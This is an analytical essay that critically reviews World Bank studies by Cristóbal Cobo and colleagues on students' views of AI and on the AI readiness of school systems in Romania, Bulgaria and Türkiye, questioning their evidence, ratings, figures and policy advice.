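Worries about jobs depended on the field. Software developers in Ethiopia, data science students in Georgia and technical students in Peru feared that AI would displace workers. Some Indonesian psychology students were calmer, because counselling depends on emotion and "AI has no feelings". Focus groups are good at bringing out reasons like this one, which a questionnaire might have missed.

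### What ten groups can show

The discussions show a range of experiences and the reasons students give for their views, but not how common any view is. Cobo and colleagues say in their annex that they are not offering solutions to generalise to a larger population, though the findings may carry over to similar settings. They are much less careful in *100 student voices on AI and education*, a World Bank blog post about the study. There they call a few students' experiences "the new normal in higher education", which discussions with about a hundred volunteers at ten institutions cannot establish.

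*Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* (Ravšelj et al., 2025) reports a much larger survey of 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories, conducted between October 2023 and February 2024. It found that 71% had used ChatGPT, but only 37% of the users who answered expected it to affect unemployment. Cobo and colleagues call the threat to careers a significant concern across regions. The two findings are compatible, because a concern can be listed as a theme even if only a few students in each group raise it. A list of themes can therefore mislead readers about how common a concern is.

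Ravšelj and colleagues also relied on volunteers, only 140 of whom came from low-income countries. The Bank study's focus groups included 29 students from Ethiopia, Mali and Rwanda, all low-income countries. The strongest argument for the Bank study is that it included students the larger survey barely reached, which makes the lack of discussion of Mali a greater loss.

The study cannot show whether AI improves learning either. Several students said that it helped them learn faster, but nobody tested them. The team also didn't talk to schoolchildren, who are the subject of most of Cobo's other advice. When university students check a chatbot's answer against other sources, they can draw on years of schooling that a ten-year-old lacks.

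### The contrast with Georgia

Cobo and colleagues write that students in "developing nations" tended to be optimistic about AI and to see it as a potential equaliser. They describe "European perspectives like those from Georgia" as more reserved, with concerns about bias, outdated information and AI's effect on human roles.

The study's only European group was 13 students at one technical university in Georgia. Georgia is a developing country by the Bank's usual standards. The World Bank (2024) classes it as upper-middle-income, along with Colombia, Indonesia, Mexico and Peru, and Cobo and colleagues describe all ten countries as "emerging".

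The groups' remarks were mixed. Mexican students also warned about misinformation and lost jobs, and accounting students in Cameroon doubted that AI was reliable enough for their field. Georgian students expected AI to save teachers time on grading and talked about hackathons and start-up programmes that build AI skills.

Students in richer and poorer countries may really differ in their concerns about AI. In the survey by Ravšelj and colleagues, the share worried about misleading information rose from 33% in low-income countries to 38% in lower-middle-income, 42% in upper-middle-income and 48% in high-income ones. But the rise is gradual, and grouping countries by income would put Georgia alongside Mexico and Peru. Other concerns ran the opposite way, with students in high-income countries the least likely to want government regulation and those in low-income countries more worried about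 social isolation. An African ministry should therefore not conclude from the Georgian contrast that its own students are untroubled by AI.

### AI fluency

The paper also sets out what students should be able to do, under the name "AI fluency", which has three parts. The first, understanding, is knowing how AI systems use data, find patterns and automate tasks. The second, use, is applying these systems to real work. The third, evaluation and contribution, is judging AI for bias, privacy, credibility and effects on society, and helping to improve it. Cobo and colleagues apply each part to three areas (AI tools, ethics and society, and careers and learning), which gives nine competencies.

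They adapted this scheme partly from UNESCO's draft framework and a digital skills framework, not from the focus groups. It goes beyond AI literacy mainly by including contributions such as creating AI systems or making them safe by design. That is too much for one heading, because every student needs to be able to check a chatbot's answer, while only a few will ever design a system. A university that plans one course for both groups will probably serve neither well.

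Cobo and colleagues also suggest that being able to create digital content may matter less now that AI can produce it. This is doubtful advice for a curriculum, because the scheme depends on people being able to judge content, and they learn to judge essays partly by writing them.

### Advice to governments

Cobo and colleagues separate "quick wins" for ministries from long-term actions. The table below lists the main examples with related student remarks.

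| Area | Quick win | Long-term action | Support in the focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Consult teachers on how they use AI | National and regional training | Strong: students described uneven staff and asked for training |
| Learning | A national essay or video contest on AI | A national programme on AI for learning | Weak: students wanted AI courses and practical skills |
| Equity | Consult women, people with disabilities and other key groups | Privacy and security in AI policy | Partial: students complained mostly of cost and connections |
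| Governance | Set performance targets for AI | Early warning systems and research institutes | None reported |
| Jobs | Use AI to map skills | Study AI's effect on jobs and revise curricula | Strong for the long-term action |

The two actions in the equity row address the students' complaints least well, since neither would make a subscription cheaper or a connection faster. Elsewhere, Cobo and colleagues suggest linking AI to existing internet programmes and tell universities to prioritise infrastructure.

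Their advice on infrastructure also includes "Sovereign AI", a policy of each country owning and controlling its AI infrastructure. They take the idea from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips this infrastructure needs. None of the students they quote asked for it, and a poor country could spend the same money on a great many student subscriptions.

They then list five common mistakes:

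- failing to invest in a culture of agility
- ignoring incentives
- keeping AI separate from other education priorities
- leaving it all to the IT department
- going to extremes, either by banning chatbots or by adopting them with few safeguards

These are the authors' own judgements. The warning about IT departments is closest to what students said, but it concerns ministries, while the students were describing gaps between university faculties. The advice may still be good, since Bank staff see many ministries at work, but it would be more convincing with examples of ministries that made these mistakes and what happened as a result.

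Cobo and colleagues propose rewarding officials who carry out AI guidelines or deal with ethical problems, which is reasonable. They also propose adding targets for innovation and technology to performance reviews, which needs more care than they give it. An official whose review depends on introducing technology has a reason to buy it whether or not it helps students.

Agility comes first on the list. Cobo and colleagues want ministries to experiment, speed up their procedures and take "calculated and reasonable risks" because AI is developing so quickly. Some students were also impatient, but their complaints were about outdated curricula and a lack of guidance. The paper quotes no students who wanted their government to take more risks.

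Rapid change is a good reason to issue guidance early and to avoid long contracts, because the product may be out of date before the contract ends. How fast a ministry should move depends on how easily it can reverse the decision. It can correct interim guidelines within weeks, but a national programme is hard to withdraw once the ministry has bought the licences and trained the teachers.

The table of actions is more cautious on this point than the passage on agility. Most of the quick wins are cheap and easy to undo, and the national programme is among the long-term actions. But Cobo and colleagues do not say what a ministry should know before it moves from the quick wins to the national programme. Cobo's later readiness studies address this gap by recommending trials before any national rollout.

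## Readiness studies in Romania, Bulgaria and Türkiye

Since 2025, Cobo and his colleagues have assessed how ready whole school systems are for AI. The World Bank calls this the Education AI Readiness Assessment and first used it in Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye. In Bulgaria and Romania, the teams mapped the AI tools available to students, teachers and school leaders, looked for obstacles such as weak internet and untrained staff, and then rated each country's readiness on a four-stage scale.

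Cobo co-wrote the Bulgarian and Romanian reports, but his part in the Turkish assessment is unconfirmed. Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar and colleagues (2025), including Ciro Avitabile, collected data between April and June 2025 for *Изкуствен интелект в българското училищно образование* ("Artificial Intelligence in Bulgarian School Education"). Chiran, Sava and Cobo (2026) followed with a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence in Romania's Pre University Education*. The Turkish findings below come from a 2026 post that Cobo signed with two colleagues.

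### The "emergent" rating

Unlike the 2024 checklist, the ladder has no points, so the team chooses the description that fits best. A "preliminary" country has scattered pilots and no strategy. A "nascent" one has partial guidelines and uneven connections. An "emergent" one has a coherent national strategy for AI in education, with dedicated funding. An "advanced" one has long-term evidence of how AI affects learning.

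Both teams chose "emergent". For Romania this is hard to square with the team's own findings.

| What the emergent stage requires | What Chiran and colleagues report about Romania |
|---|---|
| A national strategy for AI in education | None; ethical guidance expected in 2026 |
| Dedicated funding for flagship programmes | €1 billion for digital equipment, platforms and training, but nothing for commercial AI licences |
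| National platforms and data standards | A compulsory electronic register, but no common standards for connecting AI tools |
| Practical teacher training | 82,796 teachers trained in digital teaching, with little follow-up in schools |
| AI literacy in the curriculum | New high-school curricula out for consultation |
| Collaboration between government, schools and companies | Many tools and partners, poorly coordinated |

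Romania looks nascent on strategy and funding, but Chiran and colleagues rate it emergent. They argue that strong momentum with weak coordination and uneven access "is precisely what defines an Emergent system", but their definition one page earlier requires a strategy and money. A minister could take the rating to mean that the strategy is finished, even though their first recommendation is to adopt national guidance and a roadmap.

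Bulgaria has a better claim to being at the emergent stage. It has a plan for developing AI up to 2030, and its education ministry issued guidelines for schools in 2024, but the guidelines are voluntary and there is no long-term funding. Spasova and colleagues also list an action plan for AI in education for 2025–2029 among Bulgaria's policies, yet they recommend that the ministry write an action plan. Türkiye has a plan with four objectives, 15 policies and 40 actions, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Artificial Intelligence in Education Policy Document and Action Plan*. The emergent stage requires a plan of this kind, with funding.

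### Who described Romania's schools

The Romanian team interviewed 21 people in January and February 2026: five officials, seven people from AI and education technology companies, seven from non-governmental organisations, one from a national AI research hub, and the head of one rural school. They interviewed no teachers or students, which they acknowledge is an important limitation.

Two thirds of the interviewees came from companies and organisations, many of which make AI tools, distribute them or train teachers to use them. These interviewees know which tools exist and why they are hard to sell to schools, but they know less about what happens when pupils use them. They also have an interest in describing demand as strong and the government as slow.

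Chiran and colleagues conclude that the use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it, and that companies and non-governmental organisations are filling the gaps. The lack of rules is documented, and a ministry official told the team that schools already use AI, but the extent of that use is much less certain. Adservio, for example, has a million users, but its platform handles grades, attendance and messages, and the figure does not show how many of them use its AI features.

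Some statements about schools are based on very little evidence. Chiran and colleagues call students "early and enthusiastic adopters" without having spoken to any. They also write that principals double-check the output of AI tools. They interviewed only one principal, who said that her school relied on WhatsApp groups and manual checks because it had no recurring funds for a platform.

The companies' influence is most worrying in the recommendations. Chiran and colleagues propose a permanent taskforce that would approve guidance and select a list of vetted tools. Its members would include "Romanian EdTech providers" such as Adservio, EDUS and BRIO, all of which sell or supply products that could go on the list. The companies should be able to give evidence to the taskforce but not vote on which products it approves.

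Bulgaria's ministry has since commissioned another readiness study from the country's association of software companies, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools' Readiness for AI* (2026). An industry association can judge the technical side well, but a ministry also needs to hear from people with no commercial interest. A few weeks of observing lessons and interviewing teachers and pupils would have improved the Romanian study more than another seven interviews with providers.

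### Rural schools and vulnerable pupils

The evidence on barriers is stronger because much of it comes from national statistics and international surveys. Romania has some of the best fibre coverage in the European Union, yet many rural schools cannot get a whole class online at once. Chiran and colleagues judge that poor connections limit schools more than a shortage of devices does. In Bulgaria, 62% of rural principals said in 2024 that poor internet access hindered learning, compared with 29% of urban principals.

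Poverty adds to the problem. More than a third of Romania's Roma families lack regular access to a computer or tablet. Nearly half of Romanian eighth-graders fall below the baseline for computer and information literacy, and nearly half of 15-year-olds fall below the baseline for mathematics. Adults often cannot help, since only 27.7% of Romanians have basic digital skills, about half the EU average.

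Most of the six Romanian recommendations repeat Cobo's usual advice, with dates added. Chiran and colleagues also make some specific proposals that are more useful. They want coaches to observe lessons after teachers finish their training, and the school funding formula to cover software. They would also use Romania's existing data on dropout risk to direct AI support to disadvantaged schools first, then track its effects by region, income, disability and minority status.

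Starting with disadvantaged schools is fair if the tools work, but otherwise the pupils with the least help at home will be the first to suffer. Tracking therefore needs to begin with the first schools, but Chiran and colleagues leave it until 2027–2030.

### The argument about skills

Cobo, Rita Almeida and Alberto Munoz-Najar draw a broader lesson from the three countries in the World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*. They argue that skills will shape the future of AI in education more than access to technology will. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

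1. Students already use AI as a tutor and homework assistant, and teachers use it to plan lessons.
2. Basic digital literacy is no longer enough, because students must judge AI's answers and direct their own learning.
3. Students with strong foundations use AI well, while those who lean on it as a crutch may fall behind.
4. Governments are introducing tools faster than they are preparing teachers.
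5. Unless spending shifts towards skills, AI will widen existing gaps.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, for which the post cites a forthcoming work by Oakley and others. Better evidence comes from the Nigerian tutoring trial by De Simone and colleagues, in which stronger and better-off students gained more.

The post's claim that AI rewards people who are already skilled does not always hold. AI support helped inexperienced tutors most, and in Peru the older teachers gained most from the training. But these were adults doing a job. For students, what they learn matters more than the work they hand in, so the claim may still hold for them.

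The readiness studies cannot show whether AI widens inequality in education. Chiran and colleagues report that students in advantaged Romanian schools scored 80 to 100 points higher in reading than those in disadvantaged schools, which they equate to more than two years of schooling. That figure comes from the 2022 PISA tests, which students took before ChatGPT existed, so it is evidence of a large gap that AI could widen, but not that AI has widened it. Chiran and colleagues mostly write that AI "could" or "may" deepen inequality. Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar also hedge at first, but later state that AI "tends to amplify existing inequalities in skills", which interviews and usage figures cannot establish.

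To find out whether a tool widens the gap between urban and rural students, a ministry would have to give it to randomly chosen students and compare the gap among them with the gap among students who didn't get it. If urban students gained 0.3 standard deviations from the tool and rural students gained 0.1, it would have widened the gap by 0.2, even though both groups benefited.

With equal numbers of rural and urban students, detecting a difference in gains between the two groups requires four times as many students as detecting an average gain of the same size. This is because each group contains only half the students, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both estimates. A trial that needs 400 students to detect an average gain of 0.28 would need 1,600 to detect a rural–urban difference of 0.28.

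The studies also do not show that skills matter more than access. Both were in short supply, and neither team measured which shortage did more harm. Training a teacher to use an online tool will achieve little if the network fails when thirty pupils log on. The post's emphasis on skills makes much more sense once a class can get online reliably.

### What the training figures count

According to the post, over 70% of Bulgarian teachers are aware of AI tools and around half have tried them. Romania has "reskilled" nearly 83,000 teachers, almost half its teaching workforce, and Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through a national online network.

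The Bulgarian figures match a 2024 survey of 1,463 teachers that Spasova and colleagues cite. Having heard of ChatGPT is very weak evidence of readiness. A 2023 Bulgarian survey is more informative about training, since teachers rated the usefulness of their AI courses at only 5.93 out of 10.

The Romanian figure is the number of teachers who took an 84-hour course in digital teaching. AI was only part of one module, though teachers also used AI tools elsewhere in the course. By the time of the report, 59,449 of these teachers had received certificates. Türkiye has more than a million teachers, so its total is fewer than one in six. These figures all measure attendance. Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar say that AI training remains uneven and often theoretical.

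Chiran and colleagues write that 65% of Romanian teachers reported low confidence in using digital skills meaningfully in lessons, but they mistakenly treat this as showing that about one in three may lack the relevant skills. If the 65% is right, closer to two in three may lack them, and the ministry would need to support about twice as many teachers.

### The 28% rise in homework

Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar write that Romanian students are using assistants such as SARO to prepare for the Baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam, "boosting homework completion rates by 28%". Students use SARO through WhatsApp. Chiran and colleagues also say the tool "has been shown to increase" homework completion, citing a press article about a pilot with 1,900 participants.

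The number comes from SARO's developer, Digital Nation. Fodor reports in *AI-powered assistant to be implemented in Romanian schools, universities* that the company tried the tool on 1,900 "young people and adults" in its own Generația Tech programme. Those who used SARO completed 28% more assignments than those who did not. A pilot with about 1,200 school and university students was still to come. The 28% comes from a company programme that included adults, but the post presents it as a result about teenagers preparing for an exam.

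It isn't evidence that SARO caused the difference either, because people who reply to a study assistant are probably keener to begin with. Suppose that keen participants complete ten assignments each and the rest complete six, whether or not they use SARO. If 80% of users and 30% of non-users are keen, users average 9.2 assignments and non-users average 7.2, a difference of 28%.

Chiran and colleagues thank the co-founder of Digital Nation and the country director of Google Romania for feedback. Google's charitable arm gave Digital Nation $700,000 to improve SARO. These ties are a good reason to ask for the underlying data before repeating the figure, though they don't make it false. The report's annex also describes a SARO pilot in "more than 70 counties", although Romania has only 41.

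### National examinations

In their post, Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar write that national exams in all three countries rarely test critical thinking, information literacy or ethical reasoning, so schools have little reason to teach them. In Romania, students' futures depend on the Grade 8 evaluation and the Baccalaureate, and teachers tend to treat digital projects as extras, especially in exam years.

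This is plausible, and Chiran and colleagues cite an OECD review in support. But the Romanian and Bulgarian reports make the point in almost identical words, with the same examples of science, geography and social studies, so their agreement is weak evidence of a regional pattern. A ministry could easily check its own exams by counting the marks in the last five years' papers that students can earn from memory alone.

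Reform should also keep what traditional exams do well, which is to make students show what they know without a device. This is how the experiment in Türkiye revealed the harm from the ordinary chatbot. Chiran and colleagues sensibly recommend testing reasoning and interpretation in the main exams, setting clear rules on AI, and leaving technical knowledge of AI to specialised courses. Examiners could print a chatbot's answer containing two errors and ask students to find and correct them by hand.

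### Trials before rollout

The post most strongly recommends that governments gather rigorous evidence, through randomized controlled trials or equivalent designs, before committing to national rollouts. This is a marked change from the 2024 call for agility. It also goes further than the Romanian report, which calls for structured pilots and "documentation of results" but not a comparison group. Without a comparison group, a ministry could end up with another figure like SARO's 28%.

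The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more urgent and advises against delay. Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar also care about speed, but they insist that readiness is not a race to deploy more tools. The two positions conflict when a ministry wants to buy now but a proper trial would take a school year or more. By the time the trial ends, the company may have replaced the tested model.

A staggered rollout would resolve much of this conflict. If a ministry can only reach a few hundred schools in the first year, it can choose them by lottery and test students both there and in the schools still waiting. The programme starts on time, and the ministry can stop it if the results are poor, provided the contract allows this. Evaluators should focus on things that outlast a particular model, such as whether the tool withholds answers and how much the teacher supervises.

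Cost is another reason for patience. Romanian schools receive about €2,050 per pupil, which mostly covers running costs, and they may not charge parents for software. If an AI tutor cost €2 per pupil per month for ten months a year, it would take only about 1% of that funding, but the total would be €20 million every year for each million pupils.

Licences are only part of the total cost. Romania would also need better networks inside schools, technical support and coaching for teachers. Spasova and colleagues recommend replacing devices every four to five years. One EU-funded programme gave Bulgaria 85,000 devices, and replacing them on a five-year cycle would mean buying 17,000 a year indefinitely. The World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems* adds unique identifiers for students and teachers, and data systems that can exchange records. Spasova and colleagues would also give schools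 access to high-performance computing, which is hard to justify while most rural principals complain about their schools' internet connections.

Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar warn that AI is "a very expensive gamble" if an education system cannot monitor what AI does in classrooms and correct any problems. A trial costs little compared with a national programme. If a trial cost €1 million and the national licences would cost €20 million a year, the expected savings in the first year would cover the cost of the trial as long as it had at least a 5% chance of stopping a programme that doesn't work.
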